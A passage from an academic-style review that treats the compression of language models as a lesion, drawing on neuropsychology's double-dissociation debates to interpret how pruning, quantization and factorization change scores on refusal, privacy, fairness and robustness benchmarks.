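Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, examined what lesions removed from small networks. They trained 20 networks on the eight-digit task, each with 16 hidden units, and removed one unit at a time. On average, 4.75 of the 16 lesions left a network better at the main rule than at the exceptions, and 3.90 left it better at the exceptions. The others did no measurable harm or affected both sets about equally. In one network they analysed in detail, ten units each encoded a single input digit and three encoded the exceptions. Damage to these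 two groups tended to produce opposite deficits. The remaining three units had no clear role, and removing them had little effect.

These results support Shallice's suspicion that single units can act as modules. They also show that a double dissociation can correctly indicate some division of labour while giving the wrong details. In another network, which judged simple logical arguments, removing one unit caused errors only on "if … then" problems, even though that unit also responded to "not both" problems. Its response may have played no part in solving the "not both" problems, or other units may have made up for its loss. The test scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

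### Plaut's reading network

David Plaut's 1995 study is the best-known challenge to the idea that double dissociations require modules. It concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people misread words as others with related meanings, as GR did when he read "daughter" as "sister".

Patients with deep dyslexia usually read concrete words, such as "table", better than abstract ones, such as "justice". One patient, PW, read 67% of concrete words correctly but only 13% of abstract ones. Another, CAV, read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, knew of no other patient who read abstract words better. Together, PW and CAV form a crossover double dissociation, which seems to suggest that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

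Plaut used a network that he and Shallice had designed to read words aloud by way of their meanings. It had 32 units for letters in particular positions, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds. A hidden layer of 10 units connected spelling to meaning, and another connected meaning to sound. The meaning and sound layers each also had 10 "clean-up" units, which received signals from the layer and sent signals back. This feedback pulled an imperfect pattern, such as a slightly wrong meaning, towards a stable one that the network had learned, called an attractor.

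The network learned 40 words. The concrete words had more features of meaning than the abstract ones, an assumption that Plaut and Shallice took from earlier theories. Plaut then damaged the network in two places:

- Removing connections from the letter units to the hidden layer mainly impaired abstract words.
- Removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired concrete words.

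Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but to different extents. Concrete words had rich patterns of meaning, which the clean-up units could often repair after damage to the spelling connections. Abstract words had fewer features the clean-up units could use, so they relied more on accurate input from the spelling connections. This is a realistic version of the two-part system in the previous section, where both tasks depended on both parts in different proportions. A larger network would probably show the same effect, because it comes from how each kind of word uses the connections, not from a few influential units.

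*Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) reports that Plaut also found that random damage to either set of connections could produce either deficit. This is more troubling for the study of individual patients, because two patients might show opposite deficits after losing equal numbers of connections in the same place. A neuropsychologist who inferred two damaged components from their scores would be wrong, even on the loosest definition of "component".

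Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network with no hidden layer. It had 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to one another. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections of one kind. They measured error as the distance between the network's output and the correct pattern of meaning.

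Damage to the spelling connections usually impaired performance on abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies of the network did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units impaired performance on concrete words more in all but a few borderline cases. Malharin and colleagues conclude that the first result reproduces Plaut's double dissociation with damage to a single site, and that the second shows a division of labour that the network developed by itself.

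The evidence for a double dissociation at a single site is weaker than it looks. Malharin and colleagues count a copy as having a concrete-word deficit if its error is even slightly larger for concrete words than for abstract ones. Comparing the two scores within each copy is not enough to establish a crossover. Concrete words also have more features to get wrong, so equal error scores may not mean equal impairment.

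Contribution ratios may explain why the two kinds of damage had such different effects. Only one letter unit is active for each position in a word, so each meaning unit receives signals from at most four letters, and cutting one of those connections could easily change the answer. By contrast, each meaning unit is connected to 112 other meaning units, and concrete words activate many of them. Malharin and colleagues did not report contribution ratios, but they found less variation after damage to the connections between meaning units, as this explanation predicts. The same problem could have affected Plaut's network, which also had few active letters and only ten hidden units in each layer. His finding of opposite deficits at different sites is therefore stronger than his finding of opposite deficits at one site.

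### What counts as a module?

Bullinaria replies that Plaut's result is compatible with his own, because damage at each site usually has one predictable effect. He thinks they disagree only about whether to call the two damaged sites modules. Psychologists use the word in incompatible ways. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a module is innate, hard-wired and closed to information from elsewhere in the mind, whereas Coltheart's definition requires none of these. Bullinaria suggests that dropping the word would reduce confusion.

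Much of the dispute about lesions at different sites comes down to the definition of "module". Someone who calls the clean-up connections a module can say that Plaut found a double dissociation between modules, and someone who reserves the term for a component dedicated to one kind of word can say that he found one without modules, but they would agree about what happened in the network. The definition does not settle the dispute about random lesions at a single site. If those results hold up in larger networks, opposite deficits can occur even when both lesions are in the same module by any definition.

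### Frequency against regularity

Another simulation seemed to contradict Bullinaria and Chater more directly. In 1993 Virginia Marchman trained a network with 45 input, 45 hidden and 60 output units to form the past tense of English verbs. When she damaged it, its performance fell more on regular verbs than on irregular ones.

Bullinaria traced this result to the training data. Marchman had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Frequent practice protects an item from damage, just as regularity does, and in her network the effect of frequency was larger. Real languages mix frequency and regularity in much the same way. Common English verbs are often irregular, and speakers tend to regularize or abandon irregular words they rarely use.

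Bullinaria then asked what would happen if frequency and regularity were almost evenly balanced. He used a network with 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units, and proceeded as follows:

1. He trained the network on 200 regular items, which followed a consistent rule, and 20 irregular items, which had random answers.
2. He repeated the training with different frequency ratios, where a ratio of 30 means that each irregular item appeared 30 times as often as each regular one. The ratios covered five orders of magnitude.
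3. He damaged each network by increasing amounts, removing either hidden units or connections, as accuracy fell from 100% to 0%.
4. For each type of damage, he recorded the largest gap between regular and irregular items in each direction.

Irregular items failed before regular ones unless they were far more frequent, in which case they lasted longer. When they were about 30 times as frequent, the network showed large gaps in both directions. Mild damage mostly affected the regular items, and severe damage mostly affected the irregular ones.

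For a single type of damage, this is only a resource artefact. But Bullinaria also found, unexpectedly, that how fast one score fell relative to the other depended on whether he removed units or connections. This difference is enough to turn a resource artefact into a crossover. The numbers below are invented to show how.

| Damage | Regular items correct | Irregular items correct |
|---|---|---|
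| Type X, mild | 50% | 90% |
| Type X, severe | 25% | 10% |
| Type Y, mild | 70% | 95% |
| Type Y, severe | 60% | 20% |

For each type of damage, a severely damaged network does worse than a mildly damaged one on both regular and irregular items, so neither type alone produces a crossover. The crossover appears when a network with mild type X damage is compared with one that has severe type Y damage. The first scores 90% on irregular items and 50% on regular items, while the second scores 20% and 60%.

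Bullinaria's network produced a crossover in this way. It had no separate parts for regular and irregular items, and its 100 hidden units were enough to keep most contribution ratios small. The example therefore meets Shallice's demand for a strong double dissociation in a properly distributed network. It also qualifies Bullinaria and Chater's conclusion from ten years earlier, which had not considered items that differed in both frequency and regularity.

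### Comparing two types of damage

Bullinaria stresses that his result required careful balancing. That is true of large, opposite dissociations, but a crossover by itself requires much less. Imagine a state-trace plot of the regular and irregular scores. As damage increases, each type of damage traces a path from 100% on both scores to 0% on both. If the two paths differ anywhere, some pair of lesions must produce a crossover:

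1. Choose a point *P* on the path for type X that is not on the path for type Y.
2. Add the two scores at *P*. The sum lies between 0 and 200.
3. The path for type Y starts at a sum of 200 and ends at 0, so if the scores change gradually, it must pass through some point *Q* with the same sum as *P*.
4. *P* and *Q* are different points with equal sums. One of them must therefore have the higher regular score and the other the higher irregular score, which is a crossover.

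In a complicated network, two types of damage are very unlikely to affect two tasks along exactly the same path. A researcher who tries enough levels of each type of damage should therefore expect a crossover whether or not the tasks have separate mechanisms, although it may be too small to measure.

This weakens one use of compression as a lesion. If a pruned model is better at privacy and a quantized model is better at refusal, the result shows that pruning and quantization do different kinds of harm and that the two capacities respond differently to them. The capacities might have separate mechanisms, but they might also just have been trained differently. Suppose a company trained a model on many varied refusals of dangerous requests and on relatively few, very similar refusals to reveal phone numbers. The two capacities could then produce a crossover even if they used all the same weights.

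Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, found that the training data can determine which dissociation appears. They re-examined a network by Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues that stored knowledge about animals and manufactured objects. Lambon Ralph's group had argued that two brain diseases cause different problems because they do different types of damage, not because they affect different places in the brain. In the group's simulation, cutting connections impaired naming in general, while adding noise to the weights made animals especially hard to name.

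Guest and colleagues reproduced this with one set of training items but not with another. With items from an earlier study of the same model, cutting connections impaired the naming of manufactured objects more than the naming of animals. They traced the original result to how many features the items had and how often those features occurred together. They suggest that when different types of damage have different effects, the regularities of the input probably explain the difference more than the structure of the system does.

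The type of damage does not always matter. Guest and colleagues also tested five types of damage on a network that carried out sequences of everyday actions, and all except scaling the weights had equivalent effects. Their results make it risky to assume either that two types of damage are interchangeable or that a difference in their effects reveals separate mechanisms.

An even clearer example involves damage before learning. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a single network to form regular and irregular past tenses. The undamaged network got every verb right. They also trained one version with 80% of its connections missing, and another that often failed to receive the regular ending, as if a child had not heard the "-ed".

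| Network | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections missing | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending missed 60% of the time | 38% | 97% |

This large crossover does not depend on separate systems for the two kinds of verb. McClelland and Lupyan admit that a real hearing problem would affect irregular verbs too, so the contrast in children should be weaker. Another limitation is that the damage occurred before training, whereas most compression comes afterwards. The example is closer to a compressed model retrained on new data, because both the missing weights and the new data can affect its scores.

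Even retraining on the original data could give misleading results. Bullinaria points out that relearning favours the items that the network originally learned fastest. When frequency and regularity compete, this can turn a double dissociation into a single one, or a single one into a double. A comparison between a retrained pruned model and a quantized model that was not retrained would therefore be especially hard to interpret.

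### Chance

The simulations so far explain why one kind of damage might affect one task more than another. Juola and Plunkett argue that a double dissociation may need no such explanation. They trained a single-mechanism network to produce regular and irregular forms of nouns and verbs, then damaged it at random. Most lesions had ordinary effects, but a few hurt regular forms much more than irregular ones, and a few did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett describe these cases as the tails of a bell curve. A neuropsychologist who published only the most striking cases could therefore report a double dissociation by drawing patients from both tails.

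The best reply is that chance effects shrink predictably as a network becomes more distributed. Suppose a task depends equally on *n* parts and a lesion removes each part with a probability of one half. The fraction of parts that survives averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. For 16 parts this is 12.5 percentage points, so two equally severe lesions could easily have very different effects. For 10,000 parts it is only half a point. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, which weights a random lesion happens to remove should make little difference, unless the task depends mainly on a small number of weights.

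But test scores still vary by chance, however large the network. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of five percentage points. A study with many compression methods and dozens of benchmarks can produce many extreme scores by chance, and anyone who searches the results for the two most opposite models will be selecting from the extremes, much as Juola and Plunkett feared. To answer their criticism, researchers need to repeat both the damage and the tests, and report all the results instead of the most dramatic pair.

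### Choosing the pure cases

A larger network would not answer the objection in *What do double dissociations prove?* (Van Orden, Pennington and Stone, 2001) that the search for double dissociations assumes modules from the start. Researchers look for "pure" cases, patients who have lost one module and nothing else, but they need a theory of the modules to decide which cases are pure. Rival theories set different criteria, so the search for purer cases never ends.

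Bullinaria describes a patient with a reading disorder, KT, who could read all the regular and invented words in a test but only 47% of the irregular ones. Another patient, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many psychologists concluded that people have one route for reading familiar words and another for applying spelling rules. If a third patient had trouble with both irregular and invented words, a supporter of this theory could say that the injury damaged both routes and leave the patient out of the argument. But if supporters set aside every patient who doesn't fit, no patient could count against the theory.

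Davies's account of double dissociation as inference to the best explanation is a good reply. Researchers can use a theory to choose patients, but that doesn't guarantee how those patients will perform. If researchers have to add a new assumption to the theory for every case that doesn't fit, the theory becomes less probable than a rival that predicts those cases. The objection is therefore strong against researchers who discard such cases, but weaker against those who keep them and compare theories on all the evidence.

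Researchers who damage networks have less excuse for discarding cases, because they can make as many lesions as they like and report every one, but they still have to choose the tests. Someone who believes that refusal and privacy are separate could dismiss any privacy test whose score falls along with refusal by saying that it really measures refusal. This would sometimes be correct, because many privacy tests count refusals. But the researcher should decide which tests to include before seeing the scores.

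The reading cases also show that distributed networks explain some dissociations better than others. In Bullinaria's simulations, damage to a network with a single route from spelling to sound reproduced KT's difficulty with irregular words, and even the kinds of mistakes such patients make, but not WB's inability to read invented words. Chater cites WB's disorder as a single dissociation that challenges some network models of reading. WB's scores are strong evidence against those particular single-route networks because researchers had damaged the networks and knew which deficits this could produce.

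## How does compression damage a network?

Most compression methods do a little damage almost everywhere in a network, so the damage is more like Alzheimer's disease than a stroke. This limits what we can learn from them about where a capacity is located. Benchmark scores also don't measure the damage directly, because some methods adjust the surviving weights to compensate, and the rest of the network can mask part of the remaining damage.

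### Quantization

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on an evenly spaced grid. If the spacing, or step, is Δ, a weight *w* becomes

*ŵ* = Δ × round(*w*/Δ)

The error is at most Δ/2, because every number in the grid's range is within half a step of a grid point. The main 4-bit grid in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* has 15 points, which are the step Δ multiplied by each whole number from −7 to 7.

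Suppose the largest weight leading into a unit is 0.70, so a step of 0.10 covers the whole range. A weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, an error of 0.034, and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. No weight moves by more than 0.05. But if the largest weight were 7.0, the step would have to be 1.0, and both smaller weights would become 0. Quantizers therefore often choose a separate step for each unit. Some also choose a step so small that the grid doesn't reach the largest weights, and reduce those weights to the end of the grid, which can change them by more than half a step.

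Rounding changes nearly every weight, but the errors partly cancel. If a unit has 4,096 inputs, all with an activation of 1, and the rounding errors in its weights fall at random between −0.05 and 0.05, its total will typically be off by about 1.8. If all the errors had the same sign, the total could be off by as much as 205.

Activations in real models are much less even in size. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research that found that models with more than about six billion weights have a few activations roughly 100 times larger than the rest. An error in a weight that multiplies one of these changes the layer's output about 100 times as much as the same error would elsewhere. So although quantization changes weights throughout the model, errors in a small share of them may cause much of the damage.

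### Pruning

The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. It ignores the fact that a small weight can have a large effect if its input is large. Sun and colleagues' method, Wanda, takes the input into account by giving each weight the score

*S*<sub>ij</sub> = |*W*<sub>ij</sub>| · ‖*X*<sub>j</sub>‖

Here *W*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight from input *j* to unit *i*. The second factor is the norm of input *j*, which is the square root of the sum of its squared activations while the model reads sample text, called calibration data. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages from a collection of web pages.

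Suppose a unit has one weight of 0.5 whose input has a norm of 0.2, and another of 0.1 whose input has a norm of 3. Their Wanda scores, calculated by multiplying each weight's magnitude by its input norm, are 0.10 and 0.30. Magnitude pruning would remove the second weight because it is smaller, but Wanda would remove the first because its score is lower.

Wanda compares each weight only with others leading into the same unit and removes the same share from every unit it prunes. The lost connections are therefore spread evenly across the layers and units it prunes. Sun and colleagues found that comparing weights within each unit worked better for language models than comparing them across a whole layer.

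Engineers can also remove whole layers or attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier words in the prompt. This kind of pruning resembles a stroke more than any other form of compression does.

### Low-rank factorization

The usual way to factorize a matrix starts with its singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple terms:

*W* = σ<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + σ<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

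Each term detects one input pattern, *v*, and responds with one output pattern, *u*. Its singular value, σ, is the strength of the response. A truncated decomposition keeps the *r* strongest terms and discards the others.

A very small matrix shows what gets lost, although it is too small for factorization to save any space. Let a layer have two inputs and two outputs:

- Output 1 = 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>
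- Output 2 = *x*<sub>1</sub> + 3*x*<sub>2</sub>

The singular values are 4 and 2. The stronger term depends on the sum of the two inputs, and the weaker one on the difference between them. With only the stronger term, both outputs become 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub>. If both inputs are 1, the outputs are 4 and 4, as before. If the inputs are 1 and −1, the outputs change from 2 and −2 to 0 and 0.

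All four weights have changed by the same amount, but the layer still handles one input pattern perfectly and no longer responds to the other. So damage spread across every weight has had a very selective effect on the patterns the layer can handle. A capacity that relied on the difference between the two inputs would be lost.

Asante and colleagues controlled the severity of the damage by keeping different shares of the summed singular values, for example 70%, 50% or 30%. In the small matrix, this share is 4/6, or 67%. Plain truncation keeps the strongest terms, which may not be the ones that matter most to the model's answers.

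### Focal and diffuse damage

A distinction from the neurologist Steven Small's *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models* (1991) helps to classify these methods. A focal lesion damages a well-defined region, as a stroke usually does, while a diffuse lesion, such as Alzheimer's disease, damages many separate elements over a wide area. Small complained that researchers were simulating strokes with diffuse lesions, by adding noise to all of a network's connections.

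Applying quantization, magnitude pruning or Wanda to a whole model causes diffuse damage. Low-rank factorization does too, at least in the weights. Removing a few attention heads or a layer causes a focal lesion, but even a focal lesion doesn't necessarily match a function. Small points out that strokes follow the brain's blood supply. Similarly, removing a layer takes out everything that layer did.

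Small tested both kinds of lesion on a network that identified an object and its position in an image. The network had separate "what" and "where" parts that shared only their inputs. Focal damage to either part mainly impaired that part's task. Diffuse damage impaired both tasks, but object recognition suffered more. Small compared this with Alzheimer's patients, whose object recognition declines earlier and more severely than their spatial abilities. He argued that the disease need not damage the brain areas that recognize objects more than other areas, because diffuse damage can produce the same pattern. The simulation in *Category-specific semantic deficits in focal and widespread brain damage* also produced selective impairments, such as trouble with one category of object, from both focal and diffuse damage.

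Because compression damages the whole network, an uneven loss of performance shows that one task is more vulnerable than another, but not which part of the network that task depended on. Compression also can't provide the extra evidence that Teuber wanted from lesions in different places, since a quantized copy and a pruned copy of one model are both damaged throughout.

Compression methods can produce focal lesions if researchers apply them to only part of a model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, for instance, quantizes selected attention heads and leaves all other weights unchanged. But engineers who want a smaller model have no reason to compress only part of it, so benchmark studies mostly compare diffuse lesions.

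### What the selection rule protects

Pruning methods try to remove the parts of a model that matter least, whereas disease does not select neurons this way. But the measure a method uses to decide what matters may have nothing to do with refusal or privacy.

A unit might have one input that is active only when a prompt contains a dangerous request, and another that is active only when a prompt contains personal details. If the calibration data includes neither kind of prompt, both inputs will have small norms, and Wanda will tend to remove the weights on them. This will damage both refusal and privacy, even if they have no weights in common. If the calibration data instead includes many phone numbers, Wanda may preserve privacy but still damage refusal. The same model could therefore appear to have either a shared mechanism or separate ones, depending on the calibration data. This is a realistic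 worry, since Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that Wanda harmed refusal by different amounts with different calibration data.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026) show how much the pruning rule can matter in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*. They asked models 12,148 questions about people, each with too little information to answer, so the right choice was always "unknown". The other two options were a stereotyped answer and a non-stereotyped one. The table gives results for Mistral-7B, an open model, when each of three rules was used to remove half of the weights from the same layers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

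| Copy of Mistral-7B | Perplexity | Stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.37 | 28% |
| Pruned by Wanda | 4.52 | 52% |
| Pruned by magnitude | 6.29 | 41% |
| Pruned at random | 97,849 | 33% |

Random pruning damaged the model so badly that it guessed among the three options. Pruning with Wanda left the model's ability to predict text almost intact but nearly doubled its stereotyped answers. The two pruned copies differ only in which weights the rule removed, so neither fairness score alone can show how closely fairness and language ability are connected inside the model.

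The pattern does not hold for every model. At the same level of pruning, Wanda hardly changed the stereotype scores of the two other models that Rath and Maliakkal tested, although it raised their perplexity by 28% and 47%. Magnitude pruning reduced one of those models, Phi-3.5-mini, to roughly chance on the same questions. Wanda therefore looked worse for fairness than magnitude pruning on Mistral but better on Phi.

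### Does compression only subtract?

Subtractivity, the assumption that damage adds nothing new, holds for some compression methods and fails for others.

Magnitude pruning and Wanda best satisfy the assumption that damage only removes parts of a network, because every surviving weight keeps its original value. Truncating a singular value decomposition also only removes parts, if we count terms rather than individual weights. Rounding is a less clear case. It adds no new component, but it makes some weights larger, and its errors could disrupt healthy parts of the network, as in visual apraxia.

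SparseGPT, another pruning method, fails the test. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, adjust the surviving weights to compensate for each one they remove. If they remove weight *w*<sub>m</sub>, the best adjustment to the weights leading into the same unit is

δ = −(*w*<sub>m</sub> / [*H*<sup>−1</sup>]<sub>mm</sub>) · *H*<sup>−1</sup><sub>:,m</sub>

The matrix *H* = *XX*<sup>T</sup> records how the inputs vary together on the calibration data, and the last factor is column *m* of its inverse. To save time, SparseGPT works through the columns of weights in order and adjusts only those it has not yet reached. GPTQ, an earlier quantization method, compensates for rounding errors in a similar way.

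If a unit has weights of 0.4 and 0.5 and its two inputs usually rise and fall together, *H* might have 1s on its diagonal and 0.9s elsewhere. Removing the first weight without adjusting the second would then give a squared error of 0.16. The formula raises the second weight from 0.5 to 0.86, which makes up for most of the first input's lost contribution and cuts the error to about 0.03.

This adjustment works well as long as the inputs keep moving together. But suppose an unusual prompt sets the first input to 0 and the second to 1. The original unit would output 0.5, as would a unit that had only lost its first weight. The adjusted unit would output 0.86, an error caused by the adjustment rather than the missing weight. Prompts that try to trick a model into helping with something dangerous may well be unusual in this way, so a low score on them could reflect the adjustment more than the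 missing weights.

Researchers who choose Wanda for a cleaner lesion lose only slightly more accuracy than they would with SparseGPT. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, an older Meta model, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 54.9% with SparseGPT.

Distillation is the compression method least like removing parts of a network, because it trains the student's weights, even when the student starts as a pruned copy of its teacher, as in *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026). If such a student refuses as often as its teacher, its scores don't show whether the pruning spared the mechanism for refusal or the student learned to refuse again with different weights.

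### Self-repair

A benchmark score can understate the damage even when a method only takes something away from a network, because later parts of the network may compensate for what earlier parts have lost. Researchers call this self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a language model with seven billion weights compensates for damage, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave for a different prompt. They then measured the logit of the model's original answer, which is the score the model gives a possible next word before turning scores into probabilities. Often a later attention layer contributed more than before, and other late layers that normally lowered the answer's score lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these changes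 together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads on a much wider range of text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, but disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found some self-repair in every model they tested, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next and occasionally exceeded the head's original contribution.

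Part of the apparent repair comes from rescaling. Before a model computes its logits, it divides its final activations by their overall size. Losing a head usually reduces that size, so the division boosts everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this accounts for 30% of the effect, and they doubt that the rest has any single explanation.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that seem to compensate for a lesion were already active before it, counteracting the signal that the lesion removes. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to a logit and another always subtracts 70% of what the first adds, for a net effect of 0.3. If the first is disabled, the second subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0 even though no backup has become active.

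Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened the signal in four models that were judging whether statements were true, to tell such counterweights from backups. A backup should do nothing until the signal is weak, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change. Of 81 neurons and similar components, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those were counterweights. This is good evidence against backups that switch on suddenly in that task. But they had picked the 81 for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

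If they are right, self-repair is compatible with subtractivity because the surviving components keep doing what they did before, but the scores would still be misleading.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* connects self-repair to compression. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads find the right name. Deliberately coarse 4-bit quantization of ten of these heads in a small model reduced their direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. A good quantizer would do less initial damage.

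Larger models repaired less of the damage. With a better quantizer, 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in a model with 410 million weights, compared with 91% in one with 12 billion. Attention heads that suppress the favoured name seem to explain part of the difference. They suppress it more strongly in the small model, so more suppression can lift when the signal weakens. The experiment covered only one narrow task and left these heads undamaged, whereas ordinary compression would affect them too.

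Self-repair can create a dissociation between capacities that share a mechanism. Suppose refusal and privacy depend on the same attention heads, and damaging those heads initially impairs both equally. If later layers compensate for most of the loss in refusal but little of the loss in privacy, only privacy will appear damaged. Measuring the size of the disturbance would not be enough to correct for this. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that in an image model, compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the change.

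### What compression offers that patients do not

Compressed models have large advantages over patients for studying damage. Neuropsychologists rarely have test scores from before an injury, so they must compare the patient with other people. A researcher who compresses an open model still has the original and can give both the same tests. Brain scans show roughly where tissue has died, but subtracting the compressed weights from the original ones shows exactly how the weights changed. Researchers can also damage fresh copies of a model as often as their budget allows, whereas a patient's injury happens once.

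Magnitude pruning removes the same weights every time, so repeating it produces the same lesion. Independent lesions require something that varies, such as the calibration data or a random choice of weights. Random pruning must also remove a much smaller share of the weights for a fair comparison, since removing only 30% of Mistral's weights at random raised its perplexity above 40,000.

Lesions in a model are also reversible. A researcher can put the original weights back into one layer of a compressed model and see which scores recover. McGrath and colleagues add that researchers can inspect every activation, so they can watch the effects of damage spread through the network. But they note that a network has an enormous number of weights with no obvious meaning. A researcher can easily see that a weight changed from 0.234 to 0.2, but finding out what that weight did is much harder.

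## What happens to refusal, privacy, fairness and robustness under compression?

Storing a model's weights in 8 bits usually leaves its average scores on all four capacities roughly unchanged, and 4 bits often does too. Pruning, low-rank factorization and 3-bit quantization have larger effects, raising some scores and lowering others. For example, a compressed model can become less robust but seem fairer. Some of these changes are real, but others come from how benchmarks count refusals or from models no longer giving usable answers.

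### The first broad comparison

Hong, Duan and colleagues (*Decoding Compressed Trust*, 2024) tested three models with 13 billion weights each: Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna, a chat model built on the first Llama. They pruned each model with three methods (magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT), each time removing two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern that lets some chips run the model faster. They also quantized the models with GPTQ and with AWQ, which rescales weights to protect those that matter most given the model's activations. They then ran all eight parts of DecodingTrust, which cover toxicity, stereotypes, fairness, privacy, ethics and three kinds of robustness.

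Quantizing to 8 bits reduced no measure by as much as three points on a scale from 0 to 100. At 4 bits, Llama 2 Chat lost less than five points on any measure, and its ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with the quantizer GPTQ. Pruning lowered at least three measures by more than five points. At 3 bits, the largest drop with AWQ, the other quantizer, was about 10 points, on fairness. GPTQ lowered the score on unfamiliar input by about 30 points and the toxicity score by about 50. It lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by only about eight points, so checking MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage.

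These models date from 2023, and not all models collapse at 3 bits. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, used GPTQ to quantize two newer Qwen2.5 models to 3 bits, and none of the models' scores fell by more than 3.6 points. Hong and colleagues consider AWQ the safer quantizer, while Lin and colleagues favor GPTQ.

The choice of calibration data adds further uncertainty. When Hong and colleagues repeated 4-bit GPTQ with different random samples of calibration text, some scores, including fairness, varied by more than five points. At 3 bits, the variation reached 15 points. A difference of a few points between two methods therefore means little if the researchers compressed each model only once.

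### How refusals link the scores

In most of their tests, Hong and colleagues count any answer outside the expected set as a refusal, including a rambling reply to a question that calls for "agree" or "disagree". They score a refusal as a wrong answer in the main robustness test, a negative prediction in the fairness test and a safe answer in the privacy test. A change in how often a model refuses will therefore move all three scores.

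Suppose a model refuses a share ρ of all prompts, at random. Let *a* be its accuracy on perturbed questions when it answers, *l* the share of answers that leak personal details, and *g* the gap between two groups in positive predictions. The measured results are

- accuracy = *a*(1 − ρ)
- leakage = *l*(1 − ρ)
- gap = *g*(1 − ρ)

The gap shrinks because refusals lower the rate of positive predictions in both groups by the same proportion. With invented values for *a*, *l* and *g*, the results look like this:

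| Prompts refused | Accuracy on perturbed questions | Details leaked | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 30% | 20 points |
| 50% | 40% | 15% | 10 points |

Compression has only made the model more likely to refuse, but a researcher who saw only the last three columns might conclude that it had damaged robustness while improving privacy and fairness. That single change also produces a crossover between the two rows, with each copy scoring better than the other on at least one measure.

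The 8-bit Llama 2 Chat looked fairer than the original when its prompt included worked examples, because it refused more than half of the questions about people's incomes and did so about equally for men and women. At 4 bits, however, fairness improved without extra refusals, so refusals do not explain every gain.

Leaving refusals out of the calculation is no better. DecodingTrust originally did this for fairness, so a model that refused most questions was judged only on the few it answered, which may have been unusual. Hong and colleagues changed the rule for that reason. Under either rule, the scores are hard to interpret without the refusal rates, which Hong and colleagues published.

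### Refusal

The study's clearest loss of refusal occurred in the toxicity test. When told to avoid toxic content, the original Llama 2 Chat and its more mildly compressed copies responded to between 10% and 60% of the prompts, while the 3-bit GPTQ copy responded to 80%.

This copy had also become bad at following instructions in general. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, it scored 2.89, compared with 7.00 for the original and 6.42 for the 3-bit AWQ copy. In the test of unfamiliar input, it was supposed to label sentences "negative" or "positive" but often wrote "neg", "pos" or nothing at all, so part of its loss of robustness was a failure to use the right format. Refusal and robustness probably fell together here because both tests require a model to follow instructions, so their joint decline is weak evidence that they share any more specific mechanism.

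Compression does not always reduce refusal. The effect depends on the method, the calibration data and the wording of the prompt. In the privacy tests below, one compressed copy of a model refused 49% of requests, while another copy of the same model, compressed differently, refused 2% of the same requests.

### Privacy under low-rank factorization

Asante and colleagues worked mainly with the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, which was not trained as a chat assistant. They factorized its weight matrices in three ways. SVD keeps the strongest terms of each matrix, FWSVD gives more weight to parameters that matter more to the model's output, and BASEL chooses terms by their relevance to the task. The number after each name is the percentage of the summed singular values that remains, so SVD-70 keeps 70%.

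All three methods reduced the leakage of training data. With 200 tokens of context from the Enron emails, the original reproduced all or part of the right address 1.91% of the time, averaged over three measures. SVD-70 did so 0.11% of the time and FWSVD-70 0.79%. (The comparison in the paper gives the original's rate as 3.99%, but this figure matches the mathematics-trained version of the model in another of its tables. The leakage falls with either baseline.)

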